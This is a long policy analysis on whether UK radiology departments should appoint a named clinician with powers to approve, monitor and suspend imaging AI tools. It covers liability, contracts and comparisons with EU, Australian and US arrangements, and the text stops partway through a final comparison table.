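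JMW's *AI in the NHS* disputes that there is a gap. It calls Medical Protection's fears "misplaced" because clinicians have always had to verify advice with their own judgement and the law has adapted to new techniques before. There are good reasons to keep the reporter answerable. The reporter is usually the only person who has both the image and the patient's history, and may be the last person who can stop a wrong result from reaching the GP. A reporter with nothing at stake would have less reason to look properly. The patient also benefits from a straightforward claim against a hospital that can pay, instead of a technical dispute with a software company that may have gone out of business.

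The liability-sink argument is also weaker in radiology than in some other fields. A radiologist can check an AI's arrow on an X-ray by looking at the image, whereas a GP may be unable to reconstruct how an AI arrived at a recommended dose. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that most radiology systems already work as they prefer, pointing to areas and possible diagnoses without completing the report. Drafting tools are closer to the design they criticise, since the radiologist starts from a finished text and has to find any errors in it.

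Medical Protection's claim that doctors risk being "wholly liable" for following a wrong suggestion also needs qualifying. Following the suggestion is negligent only if a competent clinician would not have done so, and NHS Resolution, not the NHS employee, pays the damages. The stronger complaint is about blame, which that payment does not remove. A claim against the trust still requires a finding, or in a settlement often an admission, that a named person fell below the standard, and that person may then have to explain it to the GMC. Lawton and colleagues describe the depression, anxiety and worse that clinicians can suffer after being involved in patient safety incidents.

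Strict liability for software would help with some of these problems without removing reporters' liability. In its own chest X-ray case, Medical Protection wants both Dr A and the developer to be liable. The reform would matter most for the misleading nodule outline, where the reporter did nothing wrong and the patient may currently recover nothing. It would not help where the trust uses a tool that performs as advertised for an unsuitable purpose, or keeps a tool running after its performance has dropped. The reporter cannot prevent those failures, and the manufacturer may not know about them. A named clinician for AI could prevent them, but only with the power to refuse a tool or switch it off. Without that power, the named clinician would become a second liability sink, held responsible for failures they could not prevent.

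## Appointing the named clinician and setting the post's powers

Because no law creates the post, the named clinician's powers have to come from the trust or health board. The letter of appointment should state these powers, and everyone who may have to act on them should have a copy. If the clinician asks the PACS manager to switch off an AI tool on a Friday evening, the manager needs to know already that the clinician can order this.

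In its March 2026 monitoring guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists asks each department or trust to write local protocols that set out who is responsible for monitoring AI, how they will do it and how they will share findings from audits and investigations. A trust can use the same protocols to specify who buys, upgrades and stops a tool.

### Who appoints the holder and who can hold the post

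The trust's medical director should appoint the named clinician, on the clinical director's proposal. A clinical director can delegate only their own authority, which rarely extends to the procurement team's contracts or the IT department's servers. The medical director sits on the board and can bind both departments.

The College wants whoever monitors AI to update the clinical director regularly, which is sensible for routine business. But the clinical director is also accountable for the reporting backlog, and may want to keep using a tool that the post-holder wants to stop. The post-holder therefore needs to be able to go to the medical director or the trust's clinical governance committee without the clinical director's permission.

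The holder should be someone who reports the kind of images the tools analyse, because when the AI and a signed report disagree, somebody has to look at the image and decide which was right. A medical physicist or PACS manager may understand the software better, and the College wants medical physics, clinical engineering, IT and information governance staff involved in monitoring, but none of these staff can make that decision. The post should be open to radiographers as well as doctors. Where radiographers report most of the chest X-rays, a consultant radiographer may be the best judge of a chest X-ray tool.

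Some of the radiologists who know most about imaging AI have helped to develop it or advise the companies that sell it. They can still hold the post, as long as a deputy takes every decision about a product in which they have an interest.

### Which tools fall under the post

The named clinician's remit should be wider than the scope of the College's monitoring guidance. The College limits that guidance to AI medical devices used in diagnosis or clinical decisions and leaves out large language models, which it treats as something for staff to learn about. A named clinician with the same scope would have no authority over a tool that drafts radiology reports, although its errors can affect the patient as directly as a missed nodule.

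The post should cover any software whose output can change when somebody reads an examination, what the report says or where the patient goes next. That includes tools for detection, triage, measurement and drafting, across X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound, but not rota software. AI that helps the scanner build its images is a borderline case. Medical physicists are better placed to look after it, but the named clinician should hear about any change to it, because a change in the images can affect how well other tools analyse them.

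Checks on AI tend to miss three arrangements. A supplier may offer a free trial, which involves no purchase and so no procurement check. Another department may bring in its own tool, such as an emergency department that wants AI results on X-rays before a reporter has seen them. And a company that reports scans for the trust overnight may use AI that the trust did not choose. The named clinician cannot manage that company's software, but can insist on knowing what it is and who at the company is responsible for it.

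Trusts may also buy a tool together through an imaging network, a group of trusts that share imaging work. The named clinician at each trust then has little influence over which product the network buys, but should still be able to stop its use locally because scanners and patients differ between sites.

### Deputies, protected time and training

AI tools keep running at night and while the post holder is on leave, so the post holder needs a named deputy with the same powers. The duty radiologist should be able to suspend a tool out of hours, but not restart it or accept a new version. The clinical director is a poor choice of deputy, because the post would lose its independence whenever the holder was on leave. A small department could share a deputy with a neighbouring trust.

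The Royal College of Radiologists warned in January 2026 that each new tool currently needs its own monitoring arrangements, which adds to busy clinicians' workload. Neither the College nor the National Commission's published findings give a figure for the time this takes, so a department has to estimate it.

If a chest X-ray tool analyses 2,000 examinations a month and its result differs from the signed report in 5% of them, reviewing those 100 cases at three minutes each takes five hours. Supplier reports, meetings, incidents and questions from staff might take another seven, making twelve hours a month, or a little under three hours a week. Consultants' job plans in England use blocks called programmed activities, normally of four hours, so one tool would take about 0.7 of a block a week. Five tools with the same caseload would take 32 hours a month, or nearly two blocks a week, if the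 seven hours of other work stayed the same.

These inputs are all assumptions, and a department should replace them with its own figures after a few months. It can cut the total by reviewing a sample, or by having an audit radiographer or data analyst assemble the cases. The College advises departments to monitor low-risk tools more lightly so that monitoring does not use up the time the AI saves. The trust should not buy a tool that takes more time to look after than it saves and does not make reports more accurate or faster.

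The holder must ensure that other staff are trained before a tool goes live. The College wants suppliers to explain which patients and types of scan the tool covers, what it looks for and where it tends to fail, such as on nodules beside the mediastinum (the central part of the chest). It also suggests that staff practise overriding wrong results in a simulation. New starters need the same training, and everyone needs an update after a significant change.

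The holder's own training has to go further, particularly in statistics. If 1% of those 2,000 chest X-rays show a particular finding, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will correctly flag 18 of the 20 patients who have it, but will also flag 99 of the 1,980 who do not. Only 18 of its 117 flags, about 15%, are right. A holder who did not expect this might switch the tool off in its first month, even though it was performing exactly as its manufacturer claimed.

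He or she should also know how to keep a DCB0160 hazard log, read a supplier contract and report an incident. Anyone can report a problem with a medicine or device to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, the National Commission found that many clinicians did not know the scheme already covers AI medical devices.

### Who decides what for one chest X-ray tool

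Suppose a trust in England is considering a tool that marks nodules, effusions and collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays and moves the flagged examinations up the worklist. The table shows one workable way to divide the decisions. "Advises" means the person must have the chance to comment before the decision, and "informed" means they hear about it promptly afterwards.

| Decision | Named clinician | Clinical director | Clinical safety officer | Trust executive | Manufacturer |
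|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the tool | Advises; can refuse on clinical grounds | Advises on need and workload | Advises on hazards | Decides and signs | Supplies evidence |
| Go live | Decides | Advises on timing | Must agree | Informed | Trains staff |
| Set thresholds | Decides, within the permitted range | Informed | Advises | Not involved | Sets the permitted range |
| Approve a change | Decides | Informed | Advises; updates the hazard log | Informed if the risk changes | Gives notice and evidence |
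| Suspend | Decides alone | Informed the same day | Informed the same day | Informed | Informed; investigates |
| Restart | Decides | Advises | Must agree | Informed | Explains the fault and the remedy |
| Retire | Decides when clinical use ends | Advises | Advises | Decides when the contract ends | Hands over records |

The trust executive decides on the purchase because the trust has other uses for the money. The holder can stop the trust from buying an unsuitable tool but cannot make it buy a good one. For this product, the holder would want the manufacturer's evidence from patients and X-ray machines like the trust's own. The holder would also want written confirmation that the tool is for adults only, because somebody must then keep children's X-rays away from it.

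Before going live, the tool should run for some weeks in shadow mode, analysing real X-rays while its results stay hidden from the people treating the patients. It then goes live only if the holder decides it is good enough for the department and the clinical safety officer decides the safety records are complete. DCB0160, the standard that requires a clinical safety officer, applies only in England, so a department elsewhere in the UK needs someone else to give the second approval, such as the organisation's digital safety lead.

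A threshold is the score above which the tool flags an examination. Setting it is a clinical choice, because a lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. In a triage tool, each extra flag also pushes unflagged X-rays further back in the queue, and if the tool flagged half the worklist, flagged examinations would hardly be read any sooner. The holder should therefore set the threshold, but only within the range that the manufacturer permits, since a setting outside it would take the tool beyond its intended purpose.

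Software changes need the holder's approval because reporters cannot judge a new version from the few cases each of them sees. The RCR says its members worry about unannounced or poorly explained updates, and it wants the MHRA to review a tool after every significant change. Such a review would cover the product in general, so the holder would still have to check whether the new version suits the local scanners. The same applies to changes that a regulator has agreed to in advance under a predetermined change control plan.

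Suspending a tool is the only decision that the holder should be able to take alone and at once. If the holder suspends the chest X-ray tool by mistake, reporters read unaided and the worklist returns to its ordinary order, as it was before the department bought the tool. Little is lost over a weekend, but the loss would be larger once the department has used the AI for several years and planned its staffing around it, so the holder should keep written instructions for the old way of working and test them occasionally.

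The College lists a rise in disagreement between the AI and reporters, or a fall in sensitivity, as possible grounds for temporary suspension, but leaves the exact limits to local governance meetings. If the meeting agrees those limits before the tool goes live, the holder can cite them to defend a suspension when a colleague objects. The holder must also be free to suspend a tool that hasn't breached a limit, because the first sign of trouble may be a single alarming case.

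When a trust retires an AI tool, the post holder decides when reporters stop using it, and the trust decides when to stop paying for it, which may be months later. Between those dates, someone has to export the logs and version history from the supplier's system, in case a patient brings a claim years afterwards.

### How the post differs from existing roles

Of the three nearest roles, the clinical safety officer has the firmest official basis, in DCB0160, and already oversees the hazard log that a new AI tool needs. However, the officer may lack knowledge of radiology. An officer without it can check that the department has a plan for missed cancers, but cannot look at forty disputed X-rays and tell whether the tool is missing more than it should. A trust could appoint a radiologist to both posts, but someone else would then also have to sign the restart and go-live decisions.

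The clinical director has most of the authority that a named clinician needs, and may be a natural candidate in a small department. The difficulty is finding time to review AI disagreements while running the department. The director also has to meet reporting targets, and so would have to weigh a tool's effect on the backlog against doubts about its safety, with nobody else in the department to argue that the tool may be unsafe.

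The closest match is the person whom the College advises departments to make responsible for post-deployment monitoring. This person does or organises the work of keeping the inventory, auditing the AI's results, watching for changes in scanners and patients, checking that suppliers meet their obligations, and taking errors to the department's learning meetings. The College also encourages departments to tell it about new tools, so that its national registry can show which trusts use the same product.

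However, the College does not give the individual the power to stop a tool, a veto over purchases, a deputy or protected time. It says infrastructure, expertise and funding are essential but does not specify who should provide them. Someone in this role who finds that a tool has deteriorated can tell the clinical director but has to wait for a decision.

Departments that have already followed the College's advice can extend the existing post if its holder is a clinician who reports the relevant images. If the holder is a data analyst or PACS manager, it makes more sense to keep that person in charge of the monitoring data and appoint a clinician who can act on it.

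### What the contract has to provide

The holder cannot use several of the powers in the table without the supplier's cooperation. For example, the holder cannot approve a new version before it is installed if the manufacturer installs it without telling anyone. The trust therefore has to consider the supplier's contract as part of designing the post, and should show it to the holder before signing.

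The College publishes a list of questions for departments to ask AI suppliers, which can quite easily be turned into contract terms. The following division draws on that list, with additions on suspension.

| Subject | Manufacturer or platform supplier | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Confirms in writing which patients, images and findings the tool covers | Sends the tool only those examinations |
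| Updates | Gives notice, a version number and results of re-testing | Decides whether and when to accept |
| Performance | Reports processing times, failures and any decline it detects | Audits the tool on its own patients |
| Incidents | Investigates errors, supplies logs and passes on incidents from other sites | Reports to the MHRA itself, without waiting for the supplier |
| Training | Provides materials and explains known weaknesses | Ensures that staff complete the training |
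| Suspension | Switches off on request, without a financial penalty | Gives its reasons and shares the evidence |

The line about intended purpose matters in practice. The College cites research that could not establish, for 41% of imaging AI devices, whether they were appropriate for children, and makes the hospital responsible for getting an explicit written answer from the vendor.

Payment terms can weaken the power to suspend. If the trust has committed to pay for 24,000 analyses a year whether or not it uses them, every week of suspension wastes money, and the holder will come under pressure to turn the tool back on. The College's questions do not cover this.

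The College notes that when a department receives its algorithms through a platform, the platform supplier may provide the dashboards, audit trails and incident logs, rather than the algorithm's manufacturer. It advises departments to clarify who does what. Unless they do, each company can reasonably assume that the other is collecting the performance data. If the trust contracts only with the platform supplier, the contract should require the supplier to obtain notices and logs from the manufacturer.

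A contract cannot transfer a manufacturer's legal duty of post-market surveillance to a hospital, or release a trust from its duty to its patients.

### Whether anyone has called for a named clinician

The professional bodies have asked for much of what the post would need, but not for the post itself. The RCR's position paper of January 2026 makes five recommendations, none of which involves a named clinician. The RCR wants vendors to be open about their training data, the MHRA to require evidence in proportion to the task and the risk, and a regulator to review significant changes. It also wants a single national monitoring system and a national deliberation on liability.

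The national monitoring system would save hospitals some work, since clinicians could report errors in one place and hear quickly about problems elsewhere. It would also make a local owner more useful, because the College wants the system to alert departments to problems with their tools, and an alert sent to a shared inbox on a bank holiday may go unread.

The following month, the Royal College of Radiologists issued a joint statement with the Society of Radiographers and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), which represents medical physicists and clinical engineers. In the College's *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the three bodies ask for regulation to include "recognised roles and protected time", and for clarity about how responsibility is divided among manufacturers, healthcare organisations and professionals. They do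 not propose one named person in each department. IPEM's president, Mark Knight, came closest to addressing powers when he called for a workforce with the "capability and authority" to assure AI systems.

These bodies were responding to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA convened under Professor Alastair Denniston. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. On liability, Mondaq reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents, depending on the group, thought the legal framework was insufficient or full of significant gaps.

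People who answer a call for evidence tend to have a complaint or an interest, so the percentages do not measure opinion across the NHS, and the comments are more useful here. According to Medical Device Network, respondents wanted clearer shared responsibilities for those who deploy AI, and some wanted more comprehensive governance structures. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare concluded that each individual and institution should understand its "essential role and responsibilities", a finding that techUK, the technology industry's trade body, quotes with approval. The Commission also cautioned against creating "excessive fear" among clinicians through liability. In the foreword to its findings, it accepted that governance, oversight or training might deal with some concerns better than national regulation, and a local post would be one such measure.

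The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, makes 44 recommendations. Recommendations 24 to 34 concern responsibility and safe management across the health system, and Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* highlights three of them. Under recommendation 28, contracts would clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers and specify who delivers the necessary risk controls. Under recommendation 30, the health departments of the four nations would define what a hospital must have in place before it adopts AI. Under recommendation 33, providers would train their staff.

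The Commission's reasoning on contracts comes close to the case for a named clinician. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes its concern that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without the support to deliver them. But Mondaq and HTN describe duties that fall on organisations or whole professions, and neither mentions a named clinician in each department. Before citing the Commission in support of the post, a trust should check its letter of appointment against the wording of the recommendations, which are all listed in Annex A of the Commission's report.

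The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). Acceptance does not itself change the law. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the response sets ten priorities for the next year, and a full plan with roles and timelines should follow by spring 2027. A working group that includes the MHRA, NHS Resolution, the Care Quality Commission and the professional regulators will clarify who is responsible for what.

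Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) adds that the working group will do this within the members' existing statutory remits, so a new statutory post looks unlikely and a recommended local role more plausible. The health departments will produce an "AI readiness toolbox", which the Commission expects to help hospitals set out their governance structures, and the toolbox could include a named clinician. Trusts that appoint someone now should review the terms once the spring 2027 plan is out.

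### Blame without control

The most serious argument against the post is that it gives a trust someone to blame. The named clinician cannot inspect the manufacturer's code, set the trust's budget or make a tired colleague look twice at an X-ray. Once the policy names one person, the IT department, the procurement team and the supplier may each take a little less care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, says in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* that managing the safety of AI is not the responsibility of any one organisation. One radiologist with an afternoon a week has even less capacity to manage it alone.

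*We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe*, published in Digital Health, states that the deployer "could be a clinician or a healthcare provider". In an NHS hospital the deployer is the trust, and the letter of appointment should say so. Otherwise, the named clinician may appear to have taken on the trust's own duties.

The usual reply is that duties do not get done unless someone is responsible for them. A case in the RCR's monitoring guidance illustrates this. An emergency department used an AI triage tool to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. The tool was not approved for children, but children's scans went to the same list. A radiographer noticed a bleed on a child's scan but told no one, assuming the AI would flag it. The report came several hours late.

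Everyone in this case did their own job more or less as usual, but nobody found out which patients the tool covered, told the radiographers, or arranged something else for children. None of that work belongs to whoever reports the next scan. Afterwards the department kept the tool for adults and sent every child's head CT to the top of the list, which it could have done just as easily on the first day.

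The College describes the case as hypothetical in one paragraph and as an anonymised clinical example in another, so it cannot show how often such problems happen. A competent project team could also have spotted the problem without a named clinician. But project teams disband, and a permanent post means somebody is still responsible for asking the question when the department changes its worklists two years later. It is not known whether hospitals with a named clinician have fewer incidents.

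Trusts need a named clinician as well as a committee that brings together physics, IT and the emergency department. Relying on the committee alone might seem fairer, since it spreads the work and the blame. But a committee that meets monthly cannot stop a tool on a Saturday, and each member can leave the disagreement figures for someone else to read.

The reply therefore justifies giving the duties to a person, but it does nothing to show that the person can carry them out. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* attributes to the Commission the principle that people should answer only for what they understand and have the means to influence. A named clinician needs at least the following to meet it:

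1. The power to refuse. No tool, new use or new version reaches patients in the department without the holder's written agreement.
2. The power to suspend any tool immediately, without asking first, and a PACS or IT contact who can carry out the instruction at any hour.
3. Access to the contract, the hazard log, the version history, supplier notices and the data on disagreements.
4. Protected time in the job plan, which grows with the number of tools, and a trained deputy.
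5. A direct route to the medical director.

The medical director must be able to overrule the holder, because the holder's incentives favour refusal. The holder may face an inquiry for approving a bad tool, but will probably never hear from the patients whose cancers a good tool would have caught had it not been refused. The holder should therefore give written reasons for refusals, as for approvals. A medical director who overrules a refusal or suspension should also do so in writing, and then answers for that decision. The same should apply to requests for more time. If the holder reports that one session a week is no longer enough for five tools and the trust does nothing, the trust answers for the monitoring that lapses.

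Such an agreement does not bind a court or the GMC, and either could still examine what the holder did. It would be useful evidence to both, because it would show which decisions the holder controlled and what he or she said at the time. If a trust offers the title without these powers, the clinician should decline it, but could offer to take on the College's narrower monitoring role under a title that makes clear that someone else makes the decisions.

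## How other health systems assign the responsibility

No law in the European Union, Australia, New Zealand or the United States appears to require a radiology department to name one clinician to answer for its AI. EU law comes closest. From August 2028 at the earliest, it will require hospitals to assign oversight to particular people and give them authority. The professional standards for radiologists in Australia and New Zealand include a named post, while American radiologists prefer committees. A UK trust has to define the powers of its own post, so it can borrow from all of these approaches.

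### The joint statement of 2024

*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is joint advice issued in January 2024 by the American, Canadian, European, and Australian and New Zealand radiology societies and the Radiological Society of North America. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists was not among them.

The five societies advised departments to test a tool on their own patients before using it and to watch for falls in accuracy afterwards. They warned that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when better evidence contradicts it, may get worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the software. Brady and colleagues observed that clinicians have historically been liable for substandard care, and that with AI the developer and the hospital may be liable too, which is reasonable but does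 not help a department decide whom to appoint.

The statement is now mainly of historical interest. The American society adopted its own detailed standard in 2026. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the European Society of Radiology's recommendations for implementing the EU's AI Act, but it was written before the EU amended the Act.

### European Union

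The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device and needs approval from an outside certification body. Most software that detects, measures or prioritises findings on scans falls into this group. A drafting tool sold as ordinary office software might not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

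Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the tool and keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.

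The two articles combine the jobs of overriding a result and stopping the tool, which a radiology department has to separate. Every reporter needs to be able to override a result, which affects one patient's report, but stopping the tool affects everybody's work. A reporter who can ignore the AI but cannot get it switched off has only part of the authority that Article 14 describes, so listing every reporter as an overseer may not be enough to comply. The sensible arrangement is for reporters to override results and for one or two people to have the power to stop the tool. The Act allows this, since it does not require the overseer to be a clinician and a hospital can appoint several people.

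A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, so a public hospital may face a much smaller penalty or none.

These duties were due to reach medical devices on 2 August 2027. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of device law, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Hospitals can use Article 26 as a good description of what an overseer needs, but it may never become enforceable for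 imaging AI.

Some EU member states already require a named person for medical devices in general. In Germany, healthcare facilities that regularly employ more than 20 people must appoint a medical device safety officer with a medical, scientific, nursing, pharmaceutical or technical background. The officer is the contact for manufacturers and authorities about device risks and coordinates incident reports and recalls internally. The employer may not obstruct the officer or treat them worse for doing the job. The role is not specific to AI and gives the officer no general power to refuse a software upgrade, but the protection against reprisals is unusual and worth having.

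### What reaches Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows certain EU laws on goods, including medical device law, under the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU agreement on its trading position. The AI Act was not on the original list of these laws, and a new law of this kind is added only if the UK and the EU agree. Without that agreement, a health and social care trust in Belfast has no duty under Article 26 of the Act to assign oversight of an AI tool it uses on its own patients.

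The Act can still affect the trust indirectly. Manufacturers that sell the same product in Dublin and Belfast will probably build the override and stop functions into both versions. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if their AI's output is used inside it. A Northern Ireland trust that used AI to report scans for a hospital in the Republic might therefore have Article 26 duties for those scans only.

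The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should have a more direct effect, because it replaces a directive that already applied in Northern Ireland. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients in Northern Ireland should then be able to claim against the manufacturer of defective software without having to prove that the company was careless or argue that software is a product.

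Several other changes would help a patient harmed by imaging AI:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from its later updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
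- A reporter's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the hospital afterwards.
- The ten-year limit on claims becomes 25 years where an injury was slow to appear.

In the earlier example, a tool outlines a nodule too tightly and so hides its growth. A patient in Belfast could sue the manufacturer even if the reporter and the trust had both been careful, but would still need to show that the tool was defective. A measurement within the manufacturer's published error range may not count as a defect. In Liverpool, the same patient would have to rely on the older law, under which the software may not count as a product.

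Under the directive, an organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer. A Northern Ireland trust that retrained a nodule detector on its own scans could become liable in this way, so a trust has reason to be careful about who may alter a tool. The directive does not specify whom a hospital should put in charge.

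### Australia and New Zealand

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) sets professional standards for radiology practices in both countries. It added AI standards as a new chapter 9 in its *Standards of Practice for Clinical Radiology, Version 11.2*, which the council of its Faculty of Clinical Radiology approved on 23 July 2020.

The standards describe a radiologist information officer. Of the foreign roles considered here, this is the closest to a named clinician for AI, because it is an individual post held by a radiologist rather than a seat on a committee. The reporting radiologist still decides what to do with each result.

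RANZCR's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the standards are meant to help members achieve best practice. A professional college cannot give its members authority over a private imaging company's budget or a public hospital's servers, so the officer can switch off a tool only if the employer has agreed to give them that power. A practice that appoints nobody departs from its profession's standards, and a patient's lawyer might cite that in a claim, but RANZCR cannot fine the practice. The Royal College of Radiologists has the same limits in the UK.

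Chapter 9 is more than six years old and predates current drafting tools that use large language models. Australia's device regulator included Version 11.2 in documents it released under freedom of information law in November 2025, which suggests but does not prove that the version was still in use. A UK department that wants to borrow the wording should first ask RANZCR whether it has issued a later edition.

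### United States

#### The radiologists' standard

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the principal professional body for US radiologists, approved its first standard for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting (ACR, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026). It wrote the standard, which it calls a practice parameter, with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. ACR practice parameters take effect on 1 October of the year they are approved.

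The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the version put to the council, calls for each radiology practice to set up an AI governance group. The group oversees an AI tool from selection and local testing to monitoring and withdrawal. At least one member should be a physician who interprets images and can lead the process. The others come from medical physics, IT, data science, radiography, management and law. One person can fill several of these roles, and a vendor or regional partnership can provide some of them, which makes the model more manageable for a small department.

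The group should keep minutes of its decisions, the risks it has accepted and the conditions under which it would withdraw a tool. A member who asks for a new tool should not take part in the decision on it. The inventory of tools should include contact details for the physicians involved in governing each one, but it names them only as contacts.

Within this committee model, the American College wants each practice to decide who has authority to take a tool offline. It suggests that practices consider specific rules for stopping a tool that performs much worse in children, repeatedly receives children's scans by mistake, or produces results for children that physicians keep overriding. Such rules would have been useful in a case from the Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance, in which an emergency department sent children's head scans to a worklist sorted by an adult-only tool.

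The stopping rule seems to have been a late addition. An undated preview from the American College of Radiology, apparently an earlier draft, has nothing in its monitoring section about who can take a tool offline. The preview says only that practices may track how often physicians override the AI, while the later text calls for them to log acceptances, rejections and overrides in a standard form. The revisers evidently thought a committee that only reviews reports was not enough.

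The two drafts also differ on who may use the AI. The earlier one allows any licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without it. The later one requires a licensed physician who could do the same work unaided and can judge whether the output is valid. Many UK reporting radiographers would meet the earlier definition, but none would meet the later one.

The American College of Radiology holds that practices and the physicians who use AI are ultimately responsible for the care they give with it. It does not mention the manufacturer at that point, although the 2024 joint statement, which it also backed, did. Neither document binds a court. The American College describes its parameters as educational tools that do not set the legal standard of care, and in 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat one of its other standards as a national rule. But in a 2003 Arizona case that the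 same document cites, a concurring judge thought professional guidelines useful in deciding what standard of care applied. A patient's lawyer is therefore likely to ask a US practice with no governance group why it has none.

#### Recognition and hospital accreditation

Practices that follow the American College of Radiology's approach can apply for recognition as an ARCH-AI centre. *ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI)* sets out the criteria, which include a governance group, an inventory, monitoring and participation in Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with signed reports. Successful practices receive a badge for the waiting room. Practices attest to their own compliance, which is weaker evidence than an inspection because a governance group could exist on paper without having met since the practice applied.

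The American College of Radiology says that the first sites outside the United States gained recognition under the scheme in 2026, and the chair of its board presented the scheme at a conference of the Royal College of Radiologists and the NHS in London on 30 June. A UK department might find the criteria a useful checklist even if it does not seek recognition.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI in general. They advised hospitals to set up a formal governance structure, monitor AI tools after deployment, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance was voluntary when it appeared, and accreditation did not depend on naming anyone responsible for AI.

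#### Federal law

A 2024 US federal rule, made under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires a named person to coordinate compliance on discrimination rather than safety. As issued, it applies to healthcare organisations that receive federal funds. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. An organisation with 15 or more employees must appoint a coordinator, who need not be a clinician, for all its duties under section 1557. If an organisation refuses to comply, the government can ultimately withdraw its funding.

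This rule doesn't fit imaging AI well. A chest X-ray tool may use only the image and still perform worse for one group of patients. The general ban on discrimination covers such a tool, but a search for tools that take race or sex as an input may miss it.

In the US, each mammography facility needs a federal certificate to operate, and federal regulations require it to identify a lead interpreting physician, who has general responsibility for its quality assurance programme. The regulations were not written for AI and apply only to mammography, but they show that a legislature can make one named clinician responsible for the quality of an imaging service without making that person responsible for every report.

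Outside mammography, several US agencies share responsibility for overseeing AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies of AI governance in US hospitals together with the federal rules. One agency approves devices, another certifies health IT, a third sets conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients, and others police privacy and misleading claims. No single body oversees a tool throughout its life. The paper lists unclear accountability as one of four main gaps, along with weak monitoring after sale, poor protection against bias, and large differences in what hospitals can afford.

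### Who does the work in practice

Interviews with the people who do this work reveal more than the standards do. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people from 15 institutions for *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* between March 2024 and March 2025. Half were in the US and half in the UK, and most were radiologists, medical physicists or clinical scientists.

Almost all of them thought that the clinician who uses the AI has final responsibility for the patient. They disagreed on whether each department, the NHS or an independent body should check that the tool keeps working. One clinical scientist in the UK saw little point in planning the monitoring "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is". A US radiologist outside the academic centres said the hospital relied on vendors to report their own performance because it lacked the resources to do anything else.

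Much of the governance work was unpaid. Some participants had this work in their job descriptions, but many did it voluntarily, and some hospitals relied on medical students and trainee doctors. In the UK, some participants applied for short-term grants to cover it. If a trainee checks a tool's results for six months and then rotates to another hospital, nobody is left monitoring the tool. This is the practical argument for protected time and a deputy.

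Committees also varied in power. Some acted as gatekeepers, but one US participant's committee rarely rejected a tool and mostly asked for better documentation, partly because it feared that clinicians would bypass it if it refused too often. A named clinician with a veto will face the same problem, which a trust can reduce by requiring IT and procurement staff to check that the clinician has agreed before they connect any tool.

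Even the reporter's authority to override the AI was less secure than the standards suggest. A UK radiologist told the researchers about a case in which the AI flagged a bleed and a radiologist found none. The treating doctor had seen the AI result and insisted, in the middle of the night, on a second opinion from a neuroradiologist at another centre, but there was no bleed. Departments that show AI results to other doctors need to tell them that the signed report takes precedence and whom to call if they disagree.

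The sample is small, and all but one of the US participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise. If no one is responsible for monitoring even there, monitoring is unlikely to be better at an ordinary community hospital. Ganesh and colleagues came across the 2024 joint statement in their research, and thought participants wanted something firmer and easier to put into practice.

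### What could work in the UK

The table sets the systems beside the UK's present position. For the EU it gives the duties due in August 2028.

| System | Accept or override | Approve changes | Monitor | Stop | If nobody has the job |
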